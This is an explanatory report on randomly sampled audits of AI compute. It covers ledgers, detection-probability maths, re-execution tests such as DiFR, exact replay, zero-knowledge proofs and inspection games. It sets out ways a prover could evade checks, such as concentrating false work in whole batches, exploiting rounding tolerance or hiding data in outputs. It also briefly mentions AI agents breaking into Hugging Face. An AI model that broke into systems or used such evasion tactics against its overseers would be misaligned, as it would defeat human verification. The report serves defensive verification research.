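# Random challenges in audits of AI computing: why checks that the audited party cannot predict are harder to game

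## What an audit of AI computing checks, and where chance comes in

An audit of AI computing checks whether the owner of a large stock of AI chips has used them as it reports. The prover owns or runs the computers and makes claims about their use, and the verifier tests those claims. The prover might be a company that answers to a regulator or a hired auditor, or a state that has signed an agreement on AI with a rival. In an agreement between rivals, each side will want to check the other. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements would make every member both a prover and a verifier.

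AI chips do two main kinds of work, training and inference. In training, the chips process a large body of data to produce a model, gradually adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In inference, the chips run the finished model each time someone sends it a question. The two are hard to tell apart from outside the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered using measurements such as power consumption to classify what chips do, and judged that this would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state that wanted to hide something. So most proposals start with the prover's declared work, the computations it reports having run, and look for ways to test that report.

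### The claims under test

One claim concerns the size of a training run, which can determine whether a law applies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for instance, applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and it counts later fine-tuning towards the total. A developer close to such a threshold has a reason to underreport the size of its run.

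Another claim concerns which model a developer serves to its users. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that, before deploying a new model widely, developers must test how much it helps with weapons of mass destruction. A verifier learns little from the test if the developer then serves a different model.

An audit may also need to check the claim that the chips did no undeclared work, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate half of the problem. For declared work, the verifier wants to confirm that models and outputs were produced as the prover says and that reported test results are correct. For undeclared work, it wants to confirm that all computing at known data centres is accounted for and that no hidden data centre exists.

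Scher and Thiergart describe a method called "compute accounting" for the known data centres, in which the prover's use of its chips is recorded in a ledger. Suppose a site runs 5,000 chips for 30 days, which makes 3.6 million chip-hours. In the ledger, the prover assigns 2 million of them to a permitted training run and 1.5 million to customers' questions, which leaves 100,000 unexplained. If a forbidden training run would need a million chip-hours, it cannot fit in the unexplained remainder. To carry out the run anyway, the prover would have to falsify entries, for example by recording chip-hours spent on training as "customers' questions".

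The verifier therefore has to confirm both that the entries add up to the site's real capacity, which Baker and colleagues propose to estimate with power meters and similar sensors, and that the entries are true. Checking the total takes little enough work to do for the whole ledger. A prover can still make the total match by declaring that a job took more hours than it needed, and Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently a cluster can run a given job among the open research problems. Confirming that the entries are true takes much more work, so the verifier checks entries at random. These random checks are of no direct use against a hidden data centre, because its work isn't in the ledger. To find hidden data centres, Baker and colleagues look to whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

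### Why the verifier checks only a part

The most direct way to test a declared computation is to run it again. Rerunning everything would take roughly as much computing as the original work. The agreements that Baker and colleagues have in mind cover thousands of chips running for months, so a verifier that repeated it all would need a second data centre of about the same size.

Both the prover and the verifier must also trust the data centre where the repeat runs happen, a requirement that Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The prover fears that a thief will copy its models and data from the verifier's machines, and the verifier fears that the prover has rigged any machines it supplies. Baker and colleagues list building small clusters that both sides can physically secure as work still to do. A small cluster can repeat only a small share of what a large one did. Even where computing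 is plentiful, confidentiality is a reason to check less, because each record the prover opens adds to the risk that a secret will leak.

Human attention is also limited. In August 2026, two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They spent a total of six days on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they acknowledged that the volume of material had forced them to hand much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this analysis used about $400,000 worth of AI model credits, which OpenAI provided free. The figure gives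 some idea of what it costs to go through the records of a single incident, but it does not estimate the cost of a compute audit, because the investigators were studying how agents behaved and did not re-run any training.

### Five steps

The audits in the following sections use quite different mechanisms, but nearly all of those that test declared work by sampling follow the same sequence of steps.

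1. The prover records and commits. While the work runs, the prover keeps a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat it, and divides it into segments. A segment is one separately checkable piece of declared work, such as a few training steps or one model reply. For a training run the record includes checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights that the prover saves partway through, so that a segment can start at one checkpoint and end at the next. The prover then sends the verifier a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the record without revealing it.
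2. The verifier draws. It chooses at random which segments to check.
3. The prover opens the drawn records. The verifier's demand is the challenge, and the prover answers by handing over the data, code and checkpoints for the drawn segments and no others. The verifier compares them with the commitment, and a record that the prover has altered in the meantime will not match.
4. The verifier re-runs or inspects the work. Re-execution means running a segment again and comparing the result with the one declared. For a training segment, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, repeats the declared steps on the declared data, and looks at whether it arrives at the second checkpoint.
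5. The verifier judges the result and decides whether it has found a violation, a harmless discrepancy or something that calls for more checks.

The order of the first two steps matters most. If the prover learned which segments would be checked before it committed to its records, it could prepare honest records for those segments and write anything in the rest.

In step 5, the verifier has to allow some tolerance, because the same computation run twice on AI chips can give slightly different numbers. Chips that work in parallel may add up long sums in a different order each time. A prover can try to exploit this tolerance. Baker and colleagues list controlling this variation during inference among the practical problems they had to address. They also warn that a prover could design code and data to pass a partial re-execution while doing something other than what the prover declared. No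 reliable test for this exists yet.

A prover may also refuse to open a record. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume that a refusal indicates a violation, and they suggest that an agreement on AI could define refusal itself as a breach. An audit by random draw depends on some rule like this, because otherwise a prover with some false records would open the true ones and make excuses for not opening the others.

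### Two uses of randomness

Random numbers do two different jobs in these audits, and it is easy to run them together because both rest on the prover's ignorance.

In the first, the random number determines what the verifier checks: segments from a ledger, chips from a rack or sites from a list of data centres. The prover must not be able to predict the choice while it still has time to move its false work to where it won't be checked.

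In the second, the verifier sends the prover a nonce, a new random number on which the answer must depend. Suppose a verifier asks the prover to show that a chip is present and working. If the question were the same every day, the prover could record one good answer, sell the chip or put it to other work, and replay the recording. A new nonce in each question prevents this, because the recorded answer was calculated from a different number. Checks on a chip's location also rely on nonces, since they time how fast an answer comes back, and an answer prepared in advance would make the timing unreliable.

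An audit can use random selection or fresh values alone. A verifier might challenge every chip in a building, which involves no selection, and still need a fresh value for each challenge. Or it might draw training segments at random from a committed record and need no fresh value in the answer, because re-executing the segments already shows whether the work is real.

### An example to carry through

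Suppose that a data centre declares 10,000 equal-sized segments of work, of which 9,900 are true and 100 are false. The ledger assigns the false segments to a permitted job, but the chips were doing something that the prover wants to hide. The verifier has enough computing power and time to re-run 300 segments, or 3 per cent. Assume that re-execution always exposes a false segment and never flags a true one.

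If the prover knows in advance which 300 segments the verifier will check, it can put its 100 false segments among the other 9,700. It might know because the verifier always takes the first segment of each day, or because someone has leaked the list. Every check will come back clean for as long as the prover can predict the selection. Checking more segments barely helps. Even if the verifier re-ran 9,900 segments, a prover that knew the selection in advance could fit all its false work into the remaining 100.

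If the verifier still checks 300 segments but the prover cannot predict which ones, the prover has no safe place to put false segments. On average, three of the 300 will be false, and the audit has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The verifier does no extra computing. The difference arises entirely because the prover did not know which segments would be checked when it wrote the ledger.

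### What exists in late 2026

Outside scrutiny of AI developers has grown quickly in 2026, but the new laws and pledges deal mostly with safety practices rather than with what developers run on their chips. The strictest is the Illinois Act, which the governor signed on July 6. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. From 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act, chiefly whether it has published a safety framework and follows it. The auditor receives all materials "reasonably necessary" and must describe its methods in its report. The audit clause contains no rule on how the auditor chooses what to examine. It does call for "generally accepted auditing standards", and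 since financial auditors routinely use sampling, some random selection may come in that way.

California's SB 813, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lists as approved on September 9, deals with who may carry out audits. Under the bill, the state is to certify independent verification organisations by January 1, 2028. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, called it a "voluntary flexible framework". If that description is accurate, the bill would not require developers to accept audits, random or otherwise.

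The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary too. President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it at the end of September. Its four points, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, commit each company to internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a supervising board committee. None of the four mentions random selection. The accord also doesn't prescribe a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed.

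OpenAI cited the accord in November, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire). They will receive some of the same internal material as OpenAI's own researchers, including checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But each engagement begins with a scope agreed by both sides. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved beforehand, and must involve the company before any substantive conversation with others. METR's terms come closest to random selection. As quoted in the newsletter thezvi, they let METR sample checkpoints and set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a form of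 training by trial and reward). METR could choose those samples at random, though the quoted terms do not require it to. OpenAI still knows well in advance which run METR will examine.

Systems that would follow all five steps, with a committed ledger and random re-execution, so far exist only in proposals for treaties between states. Their designers assume a far more hostile prover than the new laws do, with a government's resources and a determination to cheat. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies they describe have yet to be built or stress-tested, and Scher and Thiergart expect the vast majority of their mechanisms to need years of research first. Harack and colleagues, the most hopeful, rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable if states tried to introduce them today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

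## Re-running a random sample of the declared work

In the example of the data centre that declares 10,000 segments, 100 of them false, a verifier that re-runs 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. The short calculation behind that figure also gives the number of checks that any other audit of this kind needs.

### The detection probability

Let p be the share of segments that are false. One random draw hits a true segment with probability 1 − p. If the verifier makes n independent draws, the chance that all of them hit true segments is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. In every other case the verifier has drawn at least one false segment, so

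detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 per cent of the segments are false (p = 0.01) and the auditor re-runs 300 chosen at random (n = 300), the chance of drawing only true segments is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent, so the chance of detection is about 95.1 per cent.

This version lets the verifier draw the same segment twice. A sensible verifier wouldn't, so the odds change slightly with each draw. The first draw hits a true segment with probability 9,900/10,000. If it does, the second does so with probability 9,899/9,999, and so on down to 9,601/9,701 for the 300th. The product of these 300 fractions, about 4.7 per cent, is the chance of missing every false segment, so the detection probability is 95.3 per cent. For n different segments drawn from N, of which K are false, the exact detection probability is 1 − C(N − K, n)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things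 from a. Nuclear inspectors use an approximation of this exact formula, while proposals for AI audits tend to use the simpler version that allows repeats.

To find how many checks a chosen detection probability P requires, the verifier solves for n, which gives n = ln(1 − P)/ln(1 − p). For P = 95 per cent and a small p, the answer is close to 3/p. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tabulates the results for a range of sample sizes, which are rounded here:

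| Segments checked (n) | Chance of detection if 0.1% is false | Chance of detection if 1% is false | If all are true, 95% confidence that the false share is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | nearly 100% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | nearly 100% | 0.03% |

In the last column, a clean audit of 300 segments means that if more than 1 per cent of the prover's work had been false, fewer than one such audit in 20 would have come back clean. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the false share is below 1 per cent.

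The table has no column for the size of the record, because size hardly matters. Each draw has a chance p of hitting a false segment whether the record holds thousands of segments or billions. Suppose that 1 per cent of the segments are false and the verifier checks 300. The exact detection probability is 97.2 per cent for a record of 1,000 segments, 95.3 per cent for 10,000 and 95.1 per cent for 10 million. The verifier gets nearly the same assurance from re-running 0.003 per cent of the largest record as from re-running 30 per cent of the smallest. A data centre can therefore grow a thousandfold without the verifier having to check more segments.

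Dividing the record into shorter segments lets the verifier detect a smaller share of false work with the same amount of computing. Re-running a segment a tenth as long takes about a tenth of the computing, so the verifier could run 3,000 checks instead of 300. The audit could then catch a record in which 0.1 per cent of segments are false as reliably as it caught one with 1 per cent before. However, the prover must keep a more detailed record, because shorter training segments require more checkpoints. The segments should also be similar in size. Otherwise the prover could put its false work into a few very large segments, and the verifier would have to compensate by selecting segments with probability proportional to their size.

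### Missed violations and false alarms

So far every check has exposed every false segment. Suppose instead that a check recognises a false segment with probability d. A single draw then leads to a discovery only if it hits a false segment and the check recognises it, which happens with probability p × d. The formula becomes

detection probability = 1 − (1 − pd)^n

If d = 0.5, the 300 checks in the example have a detection probability of only 78 per cent. Halving d roughly doubles the number of checks needed, so the verifier needs 598 to get back to 95 per cent, compared with 299 if the checks were perfect.

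This holds only if the check's failures are independent, so that each false segment carries a separate risk of exposure and more sampling can make up for chance misses. If the prover has found a reliable way to forge segments, d is zero for all of its false work, and the verifier would find none of it even by drawing a thousand times as many segments.

False alarms are at least as serious in practice. Suppose that a check wrongly flags 1 per cent of true segments. An honest prover that undergoes 300 checks would face at least one flag in 95 per cent of audits, exactly as often as a prover with 1 per cent of false work would under perfect checks. The verifier could instead react only to seven or more flags. An honest prover would collect three on average and reach seven in only about 3 per cent of audits. But a prover with 1 per cent of false segments would collect about six on average and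 reach seven in only 39 per cent of audits, so the false alarms would have cut the detection probability from 95 to 39 per cent. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a 300-check audit below 5 per cent, the check can wrongly flag no more than about one true segment in 5,800.

A verifier can do better by investigating each flag, for instance by repeating the re-run on different machines. Cankaya points out that a mismatch could result from cheating, faulty evaluation software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Detection deters much less if the prover can always blame a malfunction, but if the verifier treats every bug as a breach, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya proposes testing the system for typical false alarms beforehand and agreeing on a procedure of escalating disclosure that ends with a finding of either error or malice. The draft doesn't specify what this procedure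 would contain.

### Drawing chips instead of ledger entries

An early proposal in which the verifier samples chips also relies on the formula for imperfect checks. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, proposed that firmware on AI chips save a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory at random moments. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the logs. For each snapshot, the prover would have to supply a training transcript (the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints) that leads to exactly those weights. This last step builds on Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 scheme that researchers have since found ways to fool.

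A single snapshot from a forbidden training run would expose it, so the verifier has to find at least one chip that took part. If the run needs H operations and lasts T days, and each chip can perform a operations per day, the run occupies at least H/(aT) chips. As a share of the C chips the prover owns, this is p = H/(aTC). A chip that took part helps the inspectors only if it saved a snapshot during the monitoring period of T_m days. If chips save an average of f snapshots per day at random times, the chance that a given chip saved at least one is d = 1 − e^(−f × T_m). With one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day period, d is about 95 per cent. Shavit puts these values into the same equation and spreads the resulting inspections over the length of the run.

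The number of inspections needed depends heavily on the size of the forbidden run. If the prover has 100,000 chips, a 90 per cent chance of detecting a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations requires about 60 inspections a year. Detecting a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, with the same probability requires about 24,300, because the prover could spread that run over a year using only ten of its chips.

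Shavit also estimated that catching any run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end would take about 232,000 inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as powerful as an Nvidia H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate depends on the firmware existing and the verifier knowing about every chip. Shavit presents the system as a high-level design with open problems, and notes that many chips already sold lack the security features it requires.

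### What a re-run compares

To check a training segment, the verifier re-runs it from the saved checkpoint at its start and compares the resulting weights with those in the checkpoint at its end. This lets the verifier test a segment from the middle of a run without repeating the training before it.

Model replies are easier to check. A model writes a reply one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and each new token depends on those before it. The verifier already has the finished reply, so it can run the question and reply through the model in a single pass and see how the model would have scored every possible token at each position. This kind of pass often has three to five times the throughput of writing a reply, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). Providers usually have the model choose tokens partly at random, so to repeat the choice, the verifier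 also needs the seed, the starting number from which the provider's software generated its random numbers.

A successful re-run confirms that the ledger describes the computation correctly, but not that the agreement allowed it. Checking a model against a list of approved models is simple, but deciding whether a reply helped someone do something forbidden requires judgement. Cankaya lists the robustness of automated inspectors against manipulation as an open research question.

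### Telling rounding noise from cheating

The small differences between honest runs come from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in the last digits from a + (b + c), and the order in which an AI chip adds up a long sum depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the chip is processing at once. Even a tiny difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model chooses, and the rest of the reply then differs too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave a large Qwen model the same input 1,000 times. Although the model always chose its highest-scoring token, it produced 80 different replies.

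To deal with this, verifiers can either measure how much variation honest computing produces and flag anything beyond it, or reconstruct the original calculation so precisely that no variation remains.

DiFR (short for "divergence from reference") is a statistical test. The verifier uses the same seed as the provider and checks at each position whether its own model would have chosen the declared token. Over 98 per cent of tokens match exactly. Where they differ, the verifier records how far the declared token's score fell below that of its model's first choice. A rounding error can flip a choice only between tokens with almost the same score, so a large gap is suspicious. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold it derived from honest runs on trusted machines.

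Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using about a million tokens for each of nine configurations per model. Some configurations were honest but used different chips or software. Others deviated from the declared settings, for example by storing the model's weights with only 4 bits each, which saves a provider money. The researchers scored how well each test separated honest from dishonest batches at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, where a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. DiFR detected the 4-bit weights with a score above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as a compressed working memory, took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect.

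For the largest of the three models, honest runs on two different types of chip varied enough to hide the smallest deviations, including a slight change in how randomly the model chose its tokens. DiFR detected these deviations when the verifier and provider used the same type of chip and software. A variant that compares compressed summaries of the model's internal values needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. But it confirms only that the text could have passed through the model, so a provider could pass by writing its own text and calculating matching summaries.

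DiFR seems best suited to catching a provider that cheats consistently, such as by serving everyone a cheaper version of its model, because the verifier can then pool tokens from many replies. It is less suited to an audit in which one segment in a hundred is false, because the verifier then has to judge each segment separately. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is far above one in 5,800, the maximum for a 300-check audit. Longer segments or a stricter threshold would lower the rate, but a stricter threshold would also lower d.

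Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of the seemingly random variation between runs is deterministic. In tests with Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models on Nvidia chips, repeated runs matched bit for bit as long as the hardware and software setup and the number of simultaneous requests stayed the same. The exceptions were certain compressed models, including Kimi-K2-Thinking, whose software lets parallel processes add to the same sum in whatever order they finish.

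A verifier can therefore repeat the calculation exactly if the prover records the chip model, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips processed together. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and storing it adds one whole number per step.

The verifier does not need the same chips as the audited party. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how several Nvidia chips round numbers, then tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small model. For a text of 4,000 tokens, the program exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values in one type of component, the attention block.

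Exact replay would make each comparison a simple pass or fail. A statistical test has to accept small differences, and a cheating prover could hide messages in them. But the evidence for exact replay so far is limited to inference on Nvidia chips. The emulator does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each token, and Cankaya notes that most frontier models are of this type. The tests also did not cover training, where software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Developers can choose software that fixes the order, and Cankaya reports that they already prefer it in frontier training, but no one has yet demonstrated a bit-exact audit of a large training run.

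### Asking whether permitted work explains an output

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes checking the data that leaves the prover's computers. All traffic to and from those computers passes through the verifier's device, which records commitments to the encrypted traffic. From time to time, the verifier picks a random output and challenges the prover to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well.

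Secret work is of little use to the prover unless its results can get out. If a permitted model predicts every token with certainty, the tokens carry no other information. If it only narrows each token to four equally likely candidates, the prover could hide two bits in its choice among them, or 250 megabytes a day at a billion tokens a day. Exact replay would help here too, because better prediction leaves less room for hidden data.

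This test could therefore constrain undeclared work on computers behind the device, which a check of ledger entries cannot do. It works only if those computers are completely isolated, since a hidden cable or radio link would bypass the device. The proposal describes the architecture, possible attacks and a plan for a prototype, so there are no detection rates yet.

### What the checks cost

In the paper on exact replay, Cankaya estimates the computing needed to re-run 3,200 requests a day, averaging 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters (weights) per token. The verifier would need the raw capacity of about three large server processors, or roughly 30 after allowing for the extra work of imitating a chip's rounding. If 0.1 per cent of the declared requests were false, the verifier would have about a 96 per cent chance of detecting this with a sample of that size.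 The re-runs would take about one hundred-thousandth of the computing that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI models, would need for its daily traffic if all of it went to a model of that size.

The 96 per cent figure treats each of the 3,200 requests as an independent draw, although they come from 50 random batches of 64. This is reasonable if false requests are scattered across batches, but a prover could exploit it by falsifying whole batches. The audit would then amount to only 50 draws, and its chance of detecting falsification of 0.1 per cent of requests would drop to about 5 per cent. The verifier could avoid this by drawing its requests from many more batches, but to replay them exactly it would need to know the size of each request's batch.

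Re-execution also requires a secure place where neither side can steal from or deceive the other. A zero-knowledge proof would remove this need. It proves mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, while revealing nothing about private inputs such as the model's weights. The prover creates the proof on its own machines, and the verifier can check it on any computer. Creating a proof takes far more computing than the original work, but here too, sampling might make it practical.

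Cankaya works through a case based on zkLLM, a 2024 system that took about 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day. A company with 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests daily by setting aside 100 chips, or 0.05 per cent of its fleet. If no proof failed that day, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.028 per cent of requests were non-compliant, despite checking only one in 1.6 million. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much computation, but this extrapolates a trend from much smaller models and may not hold.

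Random sampling can also reduce the computation needed for a proof. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the prover commit to all the intermediate values of one computation. The verifier then picks a random path through the network, from the output back to the input, and checks the arithmetic at each point on it. The verifier has to follow a whole path because a substitute model often shows differences only in its later layers, so a check at a single random point would frequently miss them. This method cuts the time needed for a proof from minutes to milliseconds.

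The guarantee is weaker in return, because it covers only a prover that substitutes a model with substantially different behaviour. A slightly compressed copy might pass. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, several natural attempts to forge the intermediate values failed, but the researchers only conjecture that forgery is hard in general. The method also reveals some of the model's internal values to the verifier.

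FlashProve is a recent attempt to produce full proofs for a large model. Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the firm StarkWare, and published it as open-source software on November 2, 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. FlashProve handled about 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip. A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and checking it took 17 seconds on an ordinary 24-thread processor. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's technical report as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

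Proving a request with FlashProve takes about 72 times as much chip time as running it normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A provider that had to prove every request would need a far larger data centre. If it proved a random 0.1 per cent of requests, the extra work would be about 7 to 9 per cent of the normal amount. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the baseline for this comparison is the time needed to process prompts. Generating replies takes more chip time per token, so the percentage increase in a provider's total computing work should be somewhat smaller.

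A large service could prove less than 0.1 per cent of its requests. At 10 million requests a day, proving 0.1 per cent would mean 10,000 proofs, enough to rule out a false share above 0.03 per cent. If the verifier only needed to rule out a false share above 1 per cent, 300 proofs would be enough, and would add only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent to the normal work.

FlashProve is a research prototype that handles at most 1,024 tokens, much less than many real conversations, and works only with mixture-of-experts models. It also proves the output of a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and picks tokens without randomness, whereas commercial services generally do neither. Ticong reports that when the researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with that version's first choices, none matched at every position. A provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to its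 customers, or the verifier would have to accept a looser match, which would weaken the guarantee.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to remove this obstacle with proofs for unmodified commercial serving, and reports no false rejections in calibration tests on five models. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and the calibration tests show only that honest work passes. Song offers machine-checked mathematical proofs for the claim that false work fails.

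Checking which model is being served looks closer to practical use than checking the other claims an audit might test. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

### Single violations and unrecorded work

Sampling works well against violations that take up a noticeable share of the record. In the earlier example of a ledger covering 3.6 million chip-hours, a forbidden training run needed a million. Even if the prover hid 100,000 of those in the unexplained remainder, it would have to falsify 900,000 of the 3.5 million recorded chip-hours, or about 26 per cent. Re-running ten randomly drawn chip-hours would detect this with a probability of about 95 per cent.

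A small random sample will probably miss a single grave violation. If only one segment out of N is false, the chance that n checks include it is n/N. With 3,000 checks among 10 million segments, that is 0.03 per cent, and the verifier would have to re-run half the record for an even chance. One reply that helps somebody build a weapon could be such a violation, because it may do enormous damage while taking up no more of the ledger than a harmless reply. An agreement that aims to prevent such replies needs some way to screen every reply, or at least to direct checks towards suspicious ones.

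The other limit is that p is a share of the recorded work, so sampling the ledger cannot catch a forbidden job that the prover left out of it. Cankaya therefore combines sampling with devices that record all network traffic, and with estimates of how much work the chips could have done, to compare with what the prover declared. In Shavit's proposal, the verifier samples from a list of chips instead, so it can find work that the prover never reported. But a chip that the prover acquired secretly won't be on the list, which is why Shavit wants governments to track chips from the factory onwards.

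## Why a secret draw beats a fixed schedule

The detection formula assumes that the prover cannot predict which segments the verifier will check. A short proof shows that, against a prover that knows how the verifier chooses segments, no method guarantees a higher chance of detection than a uniform random draw.

### What a verifier can guarantee

Suppose the verifier can check n out of N equally important items, and the prover wants to falsify one. A fixed plan leaves N − n items unchecked, and a prover that knows the plan can falsify one of those. A uniform random draw gives every item an n/N chance of being checked. If the verifier checks 300 of 10,000 segments, a false segment has a 3 per cent chance of being checked, wherever the prover puts it.

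No plan can guarantee every item more than an n/N chance of being checked. The chances for all N items add up to the average number of checks, which is at most n. If every chance were above n/N, the total would exceed n. So at least one item has a chance of n/N or less, and a prover that knows the plan will choose such an item. Game theorists call n/N the max-min value, which here is the highest chance of a check that the verifier can guarantee against a prover that knows its plan.

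Similar reasoning applies to a prover with many false segments. If the prover scatters 100 false segments at random among the 10,000, any 300 segments have a 95.3 per cent chance of including at least one of them, so no way of choosing the 300 can do better. A uniform draw of 300 gives the same 95.3 per cent chance against every prover with 100 false segments, however carefully the prover arranges them.

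Even if every segment has the same chance of being checked, a verifier that draws a few entire blocks of the ledger lets the prover gather its false segments in one block and probably escape detection. Drawing whole batches of requests has the same weakness.

If some items matter more than others, the verifier should give them a higher chance of being checked. For example, a prover might gain 10 from falsifying any one of ten large jobs undetected, and 1 from any one of 90 small jobs. The verifier can check ten jobs. In a uniform draw, every job has a 10 per cent chance of being checked, so falsifying a large one brings the prover 9 on average, before any penalty. If the verifier instead gives each large job a 90 per cent chance and spreads the one remaining check over the small jobs, at about 1.1 per cent each, falsifying a job of either size brings no more than 1 on average. Drawing jobs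 in proportion to their size is suitable when the prover has to falsify a certain total of chip-hours, not just one job.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) reports a similar result for arms control: inspectors should put more effort where violators have more to gain, but should still expect violations to concentrate there.

### How likely detection has to be

A verifier that wants to prevent cheating doesn't have to be certain of catching it. An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and a party that may or may not keep the rules. Suppose that the prover gains g if it cheats undetected, loses F if the verifier catches it, and gets 0 if it complies. If the detection probability is P, cheating brings an average of (1 − P)g − PF. This is negative, so that cheating doesn't pay, when

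P > g/(g + F)

If g = 1 and F = 9, the threshold detection probability is 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, a prover who cheats gains 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 on average. At 20 per cent, the prover loses 1.8 − 0.8 = 1 on average. Avenhaus derives the same threshold for a state under an arms control treaty.

If the prover has to falsify 1 per cent of the ledger's 10,000 segments to gain anything, the verifier needs only 11 random checks to exceed the threshold, compared with about 300 for a 95 per cent chance of detection. If a single false segment is enough for the prover to gain, the verifier needs just over 1,000 checks to exceed the threshold.

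This calculation is weak because nobody knows g and F. If the penalty only equals the gain, the threshold is 50 per cent, and a verifier looking for 1 per cent of false segments needs 69 checks. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the threshold is 90 per cent and the verifier needs 230 checks. A government that expects a secret training run to give it a decisive military advantage might value that run more than it fears any sanction its rivals could impose. When violations take up a noticeable share of the ledger, the verifier can aim well above its best guess of the threshold, because going from 11 checks to 300 is a small burden compared with the harm of guessing wrong. It has no such margin when looking for a single violation.

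Avenhaus also applies the model to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. A passenger who rides without a ticket saves the fare but risks a fine, so fare dodging loses money on average when the chance of an inspection exceeds the fare divided by the fine. Munich's actual inspection rate was close to this value. Yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One reason Avenhaus gives is that the inspections were not purely random in practice, since habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start checking.

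### Why the rate can be public

The proof for the uniform draw holds even if the prover knows every segment's chance of being checked. Publishing the rate of checks therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee, and game theory suggests that it helps the verifier.

Without a public commitment, a verifier that was sure the prover complied would stop checking to save the cost. The prover would then cheat, and the verifier would have reason to start checking again. The only stable outcome is for both sides to act partly at random, so the prover cheats some of the time. In the Munich model, passengers dodge the fare with a probability equal to the cost of an inspection divided by the fine. If they dodged less often, inspections would cost more than they brought in, and the transport company would cut them.

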